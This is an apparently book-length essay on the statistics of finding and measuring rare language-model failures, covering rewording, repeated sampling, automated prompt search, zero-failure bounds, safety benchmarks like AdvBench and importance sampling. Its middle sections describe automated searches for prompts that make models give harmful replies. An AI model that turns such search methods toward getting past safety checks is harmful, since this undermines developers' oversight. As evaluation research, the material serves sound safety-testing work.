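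Some of GPT-3's apparent failures depended on how the prompt was worded. GPT-3 continued "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" with "Spanish", which Marcus listed as an error. Alexander pointed out that Americans hardly ever tell each other, in English, that they speak fluent English. When he asked instead for the likely first language of someone from Trenton, GPT-3 answered "English".

In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2026) tested an experimental model that can spend more or less computation on a question before it answers. They asked what was too big when someone who put glow sticks in jars had to buy larger jars. The model favoured "jars" with little computation and "glow sticks", the correct answer, with more. The wrong answer was a real failure, but not evidence that the model was unable to solve the problem.

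*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that, as a general rule, a failure is evidence that a model lacks an ability only if no equally good explanation allows for the model having it. *Line Goes Up?* (2025) is less charitable, arguing that adversarial questions and studies of models' internals have produced strong evidence against robust competence in many language and reasoning tasks. Both can be right, because a model may contain a method for solving a problem but not use it reliably.

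A failure rate measures a model's performance, not its competence. If a model sends a customer the wrong refund, it doesn't help the customer that the model could have calculated the right one. Competence matters more to a tester deciding where to look next. If the model lacks an ability, it should also fail other questions that require it, and the tester can collect those. If it has the ability but something interfered, the failure may disappear when the tester rewords the question or allows more computation.

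### Small changes to a question

A tester can probe for failures by taking a question the model gets right and changing the names, wording or layout. If the model then fails, the difference between the two nearly identical prompts is a clue to the cause. Changing the numbers in a maths problem is a special case with its own literature.

In *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models*, Nezhurina and colleagues (2026) tested models on different versions of simple problems, keeping the structure and difficulty the same. Models that reason before answering did clearly better than ordinary language models, but their scores still fluctuated strongly between versions.

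Kelly and colleagues built the same idea into their test. Its 544 prompts form 136 families, each with one original question and three variants. The best five models could solve at least one version in every family, but on average they succeeded consistently, across variants and repeated attempts, in only 85.8% of families. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4%. In Firestone's terms, most of these models' remaining failures look like unreliable performance, since the models can do some version of every task.

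The method is unreliable when a change that looks small to a person makes the task much harder for a model. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute over puzzles in which a model must continue a pattern of letters. Lewis and Mitchell found that models did worse when the puzzle used a scrambled alphabet, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version also requires counting positions in the alphabet, which language models do badly without a tool. The failures are real under either explanation, but we would expect them to carry over to analogies that involve no counting only if Lewis and Mitchell are right.

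### Sending the same prompt again

Repeated sampling runs the same prompt many times to estimate the probability that a model fails on a single query. The result can differ considerably from that of a single attempt. Of the 11 models that answered the car-wash question correctly the first time, only five did so consistently when Wunderlich asked ten more times. GPT-5 was right in seven of the ten attempts.

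The main difficulty is that finding rare failures takes many replies. If a prompt fails 1% of the time, 150 replies have a 78% chance of containing a failure. If it fails 0.1% of the time, the chance is only 14%. A developer with thousands of prompts can rarely generate even 150 replies to each, so they have to choose which prompts to repeat.

In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Keita and Akin Broadwater tested a way of choosing which prompts to test repeatedly. They took 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a public safety test, and sampled five replies to each from two fairly small models. They then drew a separate set of 150 replies to every prompt to see which failures the first five had missed.

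| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that failed, with 5 per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Replies that failed, with 150 per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with at least one failure in 5 replies | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts with at least one failure in 150 replies | 1,554 | 290 |
| Prompts with no failure in the 5 but at least one in the 150 | 790 | 214 |

Five replies per prompt were enough to measure the average failure rate almost exactly, but they revealed fewer than half of the prompts that could fail, so a developer using them to find prompts to fix or block would have missed most of them.

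The Broadwaters then trained a program to predict failures from a prompt's meaning and style, using only the first five replies. The program scored each prompt after training only on prompts from other categories of request. They used these scores to rank the prompts that had not yet failed. For Qwen, 201 of the 493 prompts in the top tenth failed at least once in the 150 replies, compared with about 79 expected from a random choice of 493. For Gemma, 40 of 561 failed, compared with about 21 expected by chance. A much simpler rule, which picked the prompts closest in meaning to ones that had already failed, did nearly as well. For Qwen, it found 2.40 times as many failing prompts as chance, compared with 2.54 times for the trained program.

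This is a useful saving, but about three quarters of Qwen's hidden failures and four fifths of Gemma's lay outside the top tenth. Some of the failures may also be grading mistakes. The grader, another language model, agreed with a human marker on 80% of a sample of 200 replies. With 150 replies per prompt, even one false alarm in 10,000 replies could account for about 80 of Gemma's 214 hidden failures. The Broadwaters warn that a low score doesn't show that a prompt is safe.

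### Prompts from another model, and automated search

A second language model can write test prompts far faster than a person can. The tester describes the failure to look for, perhaps with some examples, and the second model writes a batch of prompts. The model under test replies, and a grader marks the replies. The tester can then use the prompts that caused the failure as examples for the next batch, so that more prompts succeed with each round. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* showed that even new wordings of the same query can be worth trying.

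The second model may produce thousands of failing prompts that are all versions of one failure. Once it has found a weakness, the easiest way for it to produce another failure is to write a similar prompt. Testers can reduce the repetition by rewarding variety as well as failure, though the second model will still tend to miss kinds of prompt that it rarely writes. The process also selects for the grader's mistakes, because a good reply that the grader wrongly marks as bad counts as a success and goes into the next batch of examples.

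In automated search, a program rather than a person looks for prompts that make the model fail. The program starts with one prompt, makes many small changes to it, scores each version, keeps the highest-scoring one and repeats. The score measures how close the model is to failing, and is often the probability that the model gives a particular bad reply. A developer can calculate this probability even when the reply is too unlikely to turn up in a sample. The program can therefore detect a change that raises the probability from one in a billion to one in a million, which a tester reading the replies would not notice.

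The search relies on these partial improvements. Consider again the model that fails only on one particular 20-digit number. If each correct digit raises the score a little, the program can try ten values for each digit in turn and will find the number in at most 200 attempts. But if the score stays flat until all 20 digits are right, the program can only guess among 10²⁰ possibilities. A search can also get stuck at a prompt that no small change improves, even though a very different prompt would score higher. Parulekar and Liu observe that searches often find no trigger for the rarest events, which is what we would expect if, for many of those events, getting closer to a trigger barely raises the score.

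### Two errors of search

An automated search can find failures that are too rare to arise in use. If a program may add any 20 tokens to a prompt, and the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, it can choose among 10¹⁰⁰ additions. The string it finds is often meaningless, and no user would type it by accident, even at billions of messages a day. Such a string matters mainly if somebody wants the model to fail. People who probe by hand can also find failures that rarely affect users. For example, a chatbot might give a bad answer when a lawyer asks whether to wear a bathing suit to court, but few lawyers ask that, so a month spent on that failure would do little for ordinary users.

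A search also misses failures outside the area it covers. Marcus and Davis suspected that GPT-3 lacked common sense, so they tested common sense. Kelly and colleagues based their categories on mistakes people had shared on social media, so the categories probably leave out mistakes too dull to share.

Their rule for keeping questions stopped the test from filling up with ones that were too easy but, less obviously, it also removed most of those that models rarely get wrong. Five models each attempted a question four times, and the question was kept only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. If every model fails on a question 1% of the time, that question has only an 18% chance of getting into the test. At one failure in 1,000, the chance is 2%. A random sample of real queries doesn't exclude any kind of prompt in this way, but it may have to be enormous to include a rare one.

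## What a test with no failures shows

If a tester draws queries at random from the input distribution, the share that fail is an estimate of the failure rate. When none fail, the estimate is zero, which is probably too low for a language model. The number of queries is still enough to work out how high the rate might be, if the queries are independent and the grader catches every failure.

### The chance of seeing a failure

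Suppose a model has a failure rate of p and a tester sends it n independent queries. Each query has a probability of 1 − p of getting an acceptable reply, so all n replies are acceptable with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, (1 − p)ⁿ must equal 0.05, so the tester needs n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) queries. When p is small, this is about 3/p, because ln(0.05) is close to −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p.

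| Failure rate | Queries for a 95% chance of at least one failure | Chance of at least one failure in 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 200 | 598 | 99.3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 9.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 1.0% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million | 0.1% |

A test of exactly 1/p queries would contain one failure on average, but about 37% of such tests would contain none.

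### The ceiling on the failure rate

The same formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate after a test with no failures. If the true rate were about 3/n, a test of this size would have only a 5% chance of finding no failures, and at higher rates the chance would be smaller. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 3/n, because that chance also depends on how plausible higher rates were before the test. The limit is also not an estimate of the rate, which could be a thousand times lower.

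GSM8K, a popular test of school arithmetic, has 1,319 questions. A model that answers them all correctly could still have a failure rate of about 0.23%, or 1 in 440, on questions of the same kind. Kim and colleagues cite a failure rate of around 0.1% for o1, a leading OpenAI model of late 2024, on a version of GSM8K with a corrected answer key. A model with that failure rate would have about a 27% chance of a perfect score.

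A test of 300,000 queries with no failures puts the ceiling on the failure rate at 1 in 100,000. At a billion queries a day, that would still allow 10,000 failures a day. The ceiling on daily failures is three times the number of queries in a day, divided by the number in the test. To lower it to three failures a day, a developer would need a clean test with as many queries as the model receives in a day.

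Safety tests are usually too small to rule out rare failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examines eight public sets of test questions. One of them, AdvBench, has 520 prompts designed to get harmful replies. If a model gives none, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate on such prompts is at most about 0.57%, or 1 in 174. If a model gave a harmful reply to 1 in 1,000 such prompts, AdvBench would miss the problem 59% of the time. The largest set, with 2,100 questions, would miss it 12% of the time.

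Kaur, who works at the security company APIsec, nonetheless argues that critics have been too quick to dismiss these tests. Suppose we want to know whether a model fails on 1% of harmful prompts or on 0.5%. An AdvBench result with no failures is about 14 times as likely at the lower rate, so it is good evidence for 0.5%. Even one failure would favour the lower rate, because we would expect about five at the higher rate. But if the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, a result with no failures is only 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate and hardly helps us choose between them.

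### Measuring a rate takes more queries than detecting a failure

The relative standard error is the typical random error of an estimate divided by the estimate. For a failure rate it is

√(p(1 − p)/n) / p ≈ 1/√(np)

The product np is the expected number of failures, so the precision depends only on that number. An error of 10% requires about 100 failures, and an error of 1% requires about 10,000. If a model fails once in 100,000 queries, a tester will probably see a failure within 300,000 queries, but would need 10 million to estimate the failure rate with an error of 10% and a billion for an error of 1%.

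When failures are few, even a large difference in failure rates can be due to chance. *PresenceBench* (2026), which tests how well language models adapt to a user's state, compares two ways of setting up the models. One setup failed a basic safety check in 6 of 72 cases and the other in 1 of 72. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 12% of the time, so the paper does not claim that one setup is less safe.

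Comparing two reliable models is even harder. Kim and colleagues used a more efficient method than plain counting to estimate that two models failed 0.0254% and 0.0614% of the time on versions of one arithmetic problem. If each model answered 1,319 such questions, they would average 0.3 and 0.8 mistakes, and both would get perfect scores about a third of the time.

To see how many queries would separate them, let p₁ and p₂ be the two failure rates and n the number of queries to each model. The random error in the measured difference is about √((p₁ + p₂)/n). For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level, the true difference has to be about 2.8 times this error. That gives

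n ≈ 7.85 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

or about 53,000 queries for each model. We would expect about 13 failures from the better model and 32 from the worse one.

A tester can sometimes use fewer questions by giving both models the same ones, because shared failures cancel out. If the worse model failed on every question that the better one got wrong, about 22,000 questions would be enough. Using the same questions doesn't reduce the number needed if the two models fail on different ones.

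### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Engineers faced the same problem with aircraft decades ago. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a control system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for about 10 billion hours on average before it failed, so engineers testing one copy would expect to wait about 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies they would expect to wait 114 years, but the equipment was so expensive that they could rarely test more than ten.

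Language models can be tested faster, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once and doesn't have to wait for users to send queries. Butler and Finelli considered a similar case, in which a system received only one input a month in use but engineers could test each input in a tenth of a second. The expected wait would then fall to 16 days. For a language model, the main obstacle is the cost of generating and grading the replies. Butler and Finelli pointed out that checking a program's answer often takes much longer than producing it.

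Fixing each failure as it appears makes a program more reliable, but with diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give figures for a military-style command and control system. At its 40th failure the program had run for 6,380 units of time, and the estimated average time to the next failure was 289. At the 130th failure it had run for 74,364 units, and the estimate was 1,054. The total running time had grown nearly twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure had grown less than fourfold. The faults that cause failures most often show up first, so programmers fix them first, and the remaining ones take longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

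They also warn that a fix can introduce a new fault, so a program must run for a long time without failing after its last fix before testers can trust it. This seems an even bigger problem for language models, because retraining a model to correct one failure can change its replies to many other prompts. A test that found no failures in the old version therefore doesn't strictly apply to the new one.

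Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, did the same calculation for driverless cars. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no more deadly, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That distance is three divided by the 2013 death rate per mile, and a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover it. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015.

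A test with no deaths needs the fewest miles. To measure the death rate to within 20%, the company would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles, in which we would expect 96 deaths. If the cars were really 20% safer than human drivers, the company would have only a 50% chance of showing it after 5 billion miles, and an 80% chance after about 11 billion. Injuries are easier to study because they are about 70 times as common as deaths. A little under 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars injure people no more often than human drivers do.

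Strigini, quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, considers this conclusion right for anyone whose only evidence of safety is the distance driven without an accident. The calculation assumes that neither the car nor the way people use it changes.

### When other evidence can replace queries

Testers usually have evidence besides the test results. A Bayesian analysis includes it as a *prior*, which gives a probability to each possible failure rate before the test. The tester then updates those probabilities using the results.

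A tester with no other information might treat every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After n clean queries, this uniform prior gives a 1/(n + 2) chance that the next query fails and about a 50% chance that the next n queries are all clean. Littlewood and Strigini similarly found that someone who starts with almost no information must see a billion hours of running time without failure to have an even chance of another billion. Under the uniform prior, the chance that the next billion queries are all clean is about 0.03% after 300,000 clean queries.

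Littlewood and Strigini admit that such a prior is unrealistic. The uniform prior gives only a 1 in 100,000 chance that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000, and most developers would have good reason to be more optimistic. But with a more optimistic prior, much of the final confidence may come from the prior. In one of their examples, a program runs for 1,000 hours without failing, and an engineer concludes that it has a 50% chance of lasting a million hours. The engineer must have already given it a 45.8% chance before the test began.

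A tester with a strong but uncertain prior can still learn a lot from a short test. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, start from the observation that we can rarely be certain that a claim about reliability is true. Suppose a tester is 99% confident that a model's failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000, but has no idea what the rate is if that claim is wrong. If it is wrong, the model could fail on every query, so the next query has up to about a 1% chance of failing. A thousand queries without a failure practically rule that possibility out. A failure rate of around 1 in 1,000 is still possible, but the chance that the next query fails is now at most about 1 in 73,000. With a uniform prior, the tester would need about 73,000 queries without a failure to reach the same figure.

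The saving is real only if the tester has good reason to be 99% confident, which the developer's record might provide. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has succeeded n times out of n, and we know nothing else, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten models that all met the target, that is about 92%. Reaching 99% would take 98 successes in a row, and they would count only if the new model were similar enough to the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini had no convincing way to measure that similarity for software. Unlike them, a developer today may have an earlier model that has answered billions of real queries. But nobody checks most of those replies, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that failures were rare.

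Evidence that failures are rare can also come from testing a backup, such as a filter that blocks dangerous replies. Suppose a model gives a dangerous reply to 1 in 1,000 queries, and the filter misses 1 in 1,000 dangerous replies. Multiplying the two rates suggests that one query in a million will produce a dangerous reply that reaches the user. This estimate is valid only if the filter catches this model's dangerous replies as reliably as it caught those in its own test.

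Experience with ordinary software suggests caution about assuming that failures are independent. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. Different versions failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so versions can fail together even when their programmers have had no contact. Testers who check independence by counting joint failures need about as many trials as they would need to test the whole system.

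An unsuccessful search for failures can also count as evidence if the tester knows how good the search is. Kaur imagines a probing campaign that would produce a harmful reply from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it finds nothing, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If the tester instead used a fixed set of prompts, and an unsafe model failed on 1 in 1,000 of them and an acceptable one on 1 in 2,000, it would take about 4,400 clean replies to lower the odds as much. If a campaign succeeds equally often against both kinds of model, finding nothing does not change the odds, however high its success rate.

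To measure how often a campaign finds a failure that exists, testers have to run it on a model they know has the failure. According to Kaur, developers often build such models but almost never report the result. Kaur also stresses that the whole campaign is one trial. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, each building on the last reply, cannot count them as a hundred independent queries.

### Related questions count for less

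Test questions often come in groups, such as several questions about one passage or many versions of one template. If a model gets one question in a group wrong, it is more likely to get the others wrong, so ten related questions tell us less than ten unrelated ones. The usual correction is to divide the number of questions by the *design effect*:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the average size of a group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. A test of 300,000 queries then gives as much information as about 88,000 independent queries. If none of them fail, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1 in 29,000 instead of 1 in 100,000.

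Several replies to one prompt also form a group. The correlation within the group is 0 for the scattered model described earlier and 1 for the concentrated one, so ten replies to each of 1,000 prompts count as 10,000 independent queries for the first model but only 1,000 for the second.

A test with no failures gives almost no information about the correlation, because every result is the same. The tester has to estimate it from other tests or assume a value. The correction is also only approximate when failures are rare. Kaur instead recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure probability vary between groups.

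Published results often leave out the data readers need to make either correction. Kaur's example is Anthropic's report on an earlier model, Claude 2, which gave a worse reply than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 harmful prompts. If we count prompts, the 95% interval for the failure rate runs from 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five replies to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and didn't report how many of those were bad. Readers therefore can't calculate the failure rate per reply, which is the rate that matters most to users.

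### Advice for small tests and near-perfect scores

Testers usually calculate error bars for a test score using the central limit theorem, under which averages of large samples roughly follow a bell curve. They don't know the true failure rate, so they calculate the standard error from the measured one. After a perfect score the measured rate is zero, so the error bars have zero width and the result looks certain.

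Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tried this method on simulated tests with a known true accuracy. With 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, a different formula for proportions, or a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior. After a perfect score on 30 questions, the upper limit of both intervals is a failure rate of about 11%. This is slightly above the rule of three because these intervals usually leave out 2.5% at each end instead of 5% at one end. Of the methods they tried on grouped questions, only a Bayesian model that took the groups into account worked at every sample size.

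Bowyer and colleagues consider the usual method adequate for tests with thousands of questions. That doesn't hold for very reliable models, because the number of failures matters more than the number of questions. If a model fails on average once in 10,000 queries, about 37% of 10,000-query tests will contain no failures, and the usual error bars will again have zero width. Bowyer and colleagues are also wary of using strong priors to narrow the error bars, since the choice of prior can be arbitrary and bias the result. A developer who uses a strong prior should also report the result with a uniform prior.

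The meaning of a perfect score also depends on which questions it refers to. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the American standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. A model that always answers all 1,319 GSM8K questions correctly has no failures in the fixed set, so the 0.23% ceiling on the failure rate applies only to the wider population. NIST suggests a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each language model. In a demonstration on 22 leading models, this method often gave narrower error bars but required more assumptions. A perfect score would provide little data for checking those assumptions.

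Repeating each prompt can help, though how much depends on the purpose. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) sampled 20 replies from a small Llama model to each harmful prompt and labelled the prompt by the majority. A single reply matched the majority for 92.5% of prompts, and three replies matched it for about 95%, so the paper recommends at least three. That is reasonable for finding a model's usual behaviour, but a majority label hides rare failures. Even a prompt that gets a harmful reply 9 times out of 20 would count as safe.

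A tester can avoid many of these problems by choosing the test's size in advance. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI testing bodies, recommends calculating what size of difference a test could detect, using varied questions, and checking whether the test is already saturated.

Kaur recommends that developers report the number of independent trials, the number of failures, the number of replies to each prompt, the correlation between related results and the ceiling on the failure rate. In a preliminary review of nine reports on leading models, Kaur found only one harmful-reply rate given with exact counts of both failures and trials. None of the reports gave the correlation.

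## Whether rare reasoning errors cluster in particular inputs

Measuring a very low failure rate takes far fewer queries if the failures are concentrated on inputs that a tester can recognise. The tester can send those inputs more often than users would, then correct the estimated failure rate for this oversampling. Kim and colleagues tried this on school arithmetic with three small models. Failures often clustered strongly enough for the method to help, but it is less clear whether they would in larger models or on other tasks.

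### Where the templates came from

To look for clusters, a tester needs many versions of the same question. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) produced them by turning 100 GSM8K questions into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. A program filled in each template 50 times, giving 50 sets of 100 questions. The 25 models tested mostly scored lower on the new versions than on the originals, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing only the names.

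Mirzadeh and colleagues took this as a sign that language models imitate solutions they have seen instead of reasoning. In a related test, they added irrelevant remarks to the questions. In a question about how many kiwis Oliver had picked, they mentioned that five were a bit smaller than average. Some models subtracted those five from the total. The worst-affected model's performance fell by more than 65%.

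Some of the other evidence is weaker than it looks. Gemma2-9B scored over 12 percentage points higher on its best set than on its worst, but chance could easily produce a gap that large. If a model has an 85% chance of getting each question right, its score on 100 questions has a standard deviation of about 3.6 points, so the best and worst of 50 sets would differ by about 16 points on average.

In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the models, taking into account that versions of the same question are related, and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the original questions, and after they corrected for this, half of the remaining effects were no longer significant. The earlier study is therefore poor evidence about reasoning in general, but its templates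 are useful for finding which numbers a particular model gets wrong.

### One value, most of the failures

Kim and colleagues wrote nine templates whose blanks could take a wider range of numbers, giving each template about 100,000 versions. They tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b at its low reasoning setting. They stored between 16 and 40 replies to each version and drew from these to simulate votes. In the strongest cases, a single value in one blank accounted for more than 80% of the failures.

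| Model | Question | Value | Share of versions with this value | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math | Sugar and water in a drink | 1 part water | 7% | 86% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Coloured balls | 2/7 of the golf balls are blue | 3% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Fruit harvest | 35 units of land | 11% | 81% |

In one version of the ball question, Jamie can juggle 168 balls, half of them are golf balls, and 2/7 of the golf balls are blue. gpt-oss-20b correctly worked out that there were 84 golf balls, but then gave 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24. Qwen unnecessarily converted cups of water into teaspoons, an easy mistake to make because its question adds teaspoons of sugar to cups of water. The names of people and places made little difference.

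The numbers in a question sometimes seem to interfere with each other. In one version, a 1,920-foot whale has 12 remoras attached, each 192 inches long, and the question asks for their combined length as a percentage of the whale's. The remoras total 192 feet, so the answer is 10%. In five of eight replies, gpt-oss-20b used 192 feet instead of 1,920 as the whale's length and answered 100%.

Not every template had such a clear cluster. For each blank in a template, Kim and colleagues measured clustering as the share of failures that would have to move to a different value for the failures to be spread evenly. This is 0 when they are already even and close to 1 when one of many values causes every failure. For Gemini on a question about popcorn, the most uneven blank scored only about 0.2.

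By the same measure, Gemini's failures on the fruit question were extremely clustered. With 16 answers per vote, the measure implies that about 99% of failures had the same area of land and about 99% had the same number of fruits per unit of land. The model repeatedly made a mistake when multiplying 35 by 43. Only one in 540 versions of the question includes that multiplication, and the vote must have been wrong on that version about half the time.

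### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* means drawing failure-prone cases more often than they occur, then weighting each result down to correct for it. Let D(x) be the frequency of input x in the input distribution, as before, and Q(x) its frequency in the test. After N trials,

estimated failure rate = (1/N) Σ f(xᵢ) · D(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)

where f(xᵢ) is 1 if trial i failed and 0 if it didn't. If the tester draws an input ten times too often, each failure on it counts as a tenth of a failure. The estimate is correct on average as long as Q gives some chance to every input that can fail.

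Suppose a blank has 100 equally likely values. The model fails 5% of the time on one of them and never on the rest, so its failure rate is 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000. Estimating this rate by direct sampling with a relative standard error of 10% requires about 100 failures, and therefore about 200,000 trials.

Now suppose the tester uses the bad value in half of the trials. One trial in 40 will fail, and each failure counts as 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 of a failure. Multiplying 1/40 by 0.02 gives 0.0005, the correct rate. The tester needs only about 3,900 trials for the same precision, about 51 times fewer.

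If the tester used the bad value in every trial, 1,900 trials would be enough, but the estimate would miss any failures on the other 99 values. Even if those values get half the trials, the test may miss their failures, and a few scattered failures can undo most of the benefit of focusing on the bad value. Suppose the model also fails once in 10,000 trials on each of the other values, which raises the true failure rate by about a fifth. In a test of 3,900 trials, there is about an 82% chance that none of these extra failures appears, and the tester would then report too low a rate and understate its error. If one does appear, it counts as almost two failures and doubles the estimate.

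*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) applies the same principle to a model's outputs instead of its inputs by sampling from a distribution that makes the rare replies more likely.

### The cross-entropy method

A tester usually doesn't know in advance which values are bad. Kim and colleagues find them with the *cross-entropy method*, which works as follows:

1. Give every value in each blank the same chance.
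2. Draw a batch of questions and have the model vote on each. The batches in the study ranged from 500 to 100,000 questions.
3. Keep the questions that failed. For each blank, calculate the share of failures that had each value, using the weights from importance sampling so that values drawn more often don't look worse than they are.
4. Move each value's chance a tenth of the way towards its share of the failures. If nothing failed, leave the chances alone.
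5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for ten rounds in all.
6. Mix in the original distribution, so that it supplies 10%, 30% or 50% of the draws and every input remains possible.
7. Draw the final sample and estimate the failure rate with the formula above.

The fraction 2/7 in the ball question is one of 31 fractions, so it starts with a 3.2% chance of being chosen. If it causes 82% of the failures and each batch accurately reflects that share, its chance rises to about 11% after one round and 55% after ten. Mixing in 10% of the original distribution lowers the 55% to about 49%, almost the same as in the worked example.

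The trials from the ten rounds also count towards the estimate, so the search needs no extra trials if the tester already wants a large sample. However, the method adjusts each blank separately. If a model failed on both 35 × 43 and 20 × 17, the method would also draw more of 35 × 17 and 20 × 43, even though the model might answer those correctly.

### How much the method saved

Kim and colleagues compared how many trials direct sampling and their method needed to produce confidence intervals of the same width. The largest difference was for Gemini on the fruit question with 16 answers per vote, where direct sampling needed 156 times as many trials. With fewer answers per vote, the two methods needed almost the same number of trials on that question.

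| Answers per vote | Failure rate | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.870% | 1.06-fold |
| 8 | 0.127% | 2.75-fold |
| 16 | 0.095% | 156-fold |

Increasing the number of answers from 8 to 16 removed only a quarter of the failures. Most of the removed failures were probably scattered ones, which have large weights and so account for a much larger share of the estimate's error than of the failures.

Most savings were much smaller than 156-fold. When the original distribution supplied 10% of the draws, the median of the 52 reported savings was about 2.8-fold. Of these, 34 were more than twofold, but only six were more than tenfold. A few settings showed no saving, including Gemini on the popcorn question, where failures were common (2.6%) and spread out.

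Even these figures somewhat overstate how well the method would work in practice. The researchers tried many batch and sample sizes and reported the best combinations among those whose 99% intervals contained the true failure rate about 99% of the time. They could check this because they had already stored replies to all the questions. A tester who needs the method wouldn't have those replies and would have to guess the settings. Each trial is also a whole vote, so a trial with 16 answers requires 16 replies.

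The method did reveal differences that an ordinary test would miss. On the question about remoras, with 16 answers per vote, all three models were more than 99.9% accurate, yet Qwen failed about 2.4 times as often as gpt-oss-20b, with Gemini in between. But the ranking didn't hold on every template. On a question about dice, Gemini failed 0.335% of the time, gpt-oss-20b 2.55% and Qwen 7.21%. (The paper describes all the error rates as well below 1%, but its own results show otherwise.)

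The "five nines" in the paper's title means 99.999% accuracy. In a million queries, a model with that accuracy fails 10 times and one with 99.9% accuracy fails 1,000 times. This is a hundredfold difference, which Kim and colleagues mistakenly call an order of magnitude. The lowest failure rate they measured was 0.017%, 17 times the five-nines rate.

Some combinations of model and template had no failures in a million simulated trials, so the researchers could give only an upper bound on the failure rate of 0.00053%, or about 1 in 189,000. But the trials reused stored replies, and there were only enough of these for at most about 500,000 separate votes of eight, so the bound should be at least twice as high.

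### Whether larger models would fail in the same way

Voting is designed to remove scattered errors, so the failures that remain are bound to look more concentrated. On the question about sugar and water, increasing the vote from 4 answers to 16 reduced Qwen's failure rate from 0.295% to 0.020%, a drop of about 93%. On the fruit question, the drop was only 30%. Most users receive a single reply rather than a vote, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method may work less well on single replies.

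The templates also make the search much easier, because each template has a handful of blanks and the possible values for each blank are known. Real queries have no blanks, so a tester would first have to decide which features to vary, and might leave out the one the errors depend on.

The researchers chose small models to save computation and tested none of the leading ones. Clustering was generally stronger where failures were rarer, so it might increase as models improve. But 9 of the 27 combinations of model and template produced no failures that could reveal a pattern. Nobody knows whether failures cluster in those combinations, which are the ones most like a leading model answering school arithmetic.

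The method also cannot adjust its sampling until a failure occurs. If a model fails once in 100,000 trials and the tester uses ten batches of 1,000 questions, there is a 90% chance that no failure occurs and the sampling never changes. This may be why, with 4 answers per vote, the saving was only about twofold for Qwen on a question about placing objects on trays. Failures in that case were strongly clustered but occurred in only 0.02% of trials.

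Measuring a failure rate to within 10% by direct sampling takes about 100 times as many trials as finding the first failure. Once a tester has found some failures, the method can eliminate most of the trials needed to measure the rate, but the tester still has to run the trials needed to find those failures.

### Evidence from other tasks

Vendrow and colleagues found clusters of errors in some of the leading models of early 2025. They read the reasoning behind individual mistakes, guessed the causes, and tested their guesses by generating similar questions. One question asked how many six-seat buses a school needed for 4,422 students. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly calculated 737, then rounded up to 738 although 737 was already a whole number. On similar questions whose answer was a prime number, the model made this mistake 20% of the time.

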